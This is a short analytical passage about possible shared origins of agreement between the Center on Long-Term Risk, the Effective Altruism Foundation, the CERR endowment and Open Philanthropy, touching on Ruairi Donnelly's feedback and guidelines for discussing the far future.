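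A shared origin may explain the agreement between CLR and the endowment better than either one influencing the other. EAF thanked Ruairi Donnelly for feedback on its plans for 2020, which set out its work on AI conflict. Donnelly had co-founded CERR that same year. He may have influenced those plans, or they may have influenced how he later spent CERR's money. He and EAF's staff may also have agreed already, after years in the same small circle.

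A recorded disagreement would help separate these possibilities, because it would show who gave way. No disagreement between CLR and CERR is known. EAF and Open Philanthropy did disagree about how to discuss the far future, and both adopted new guidelines, although EAF's guidelines required more of its own side. EAF then continued the research on AI conflict that it had planned before the grant.
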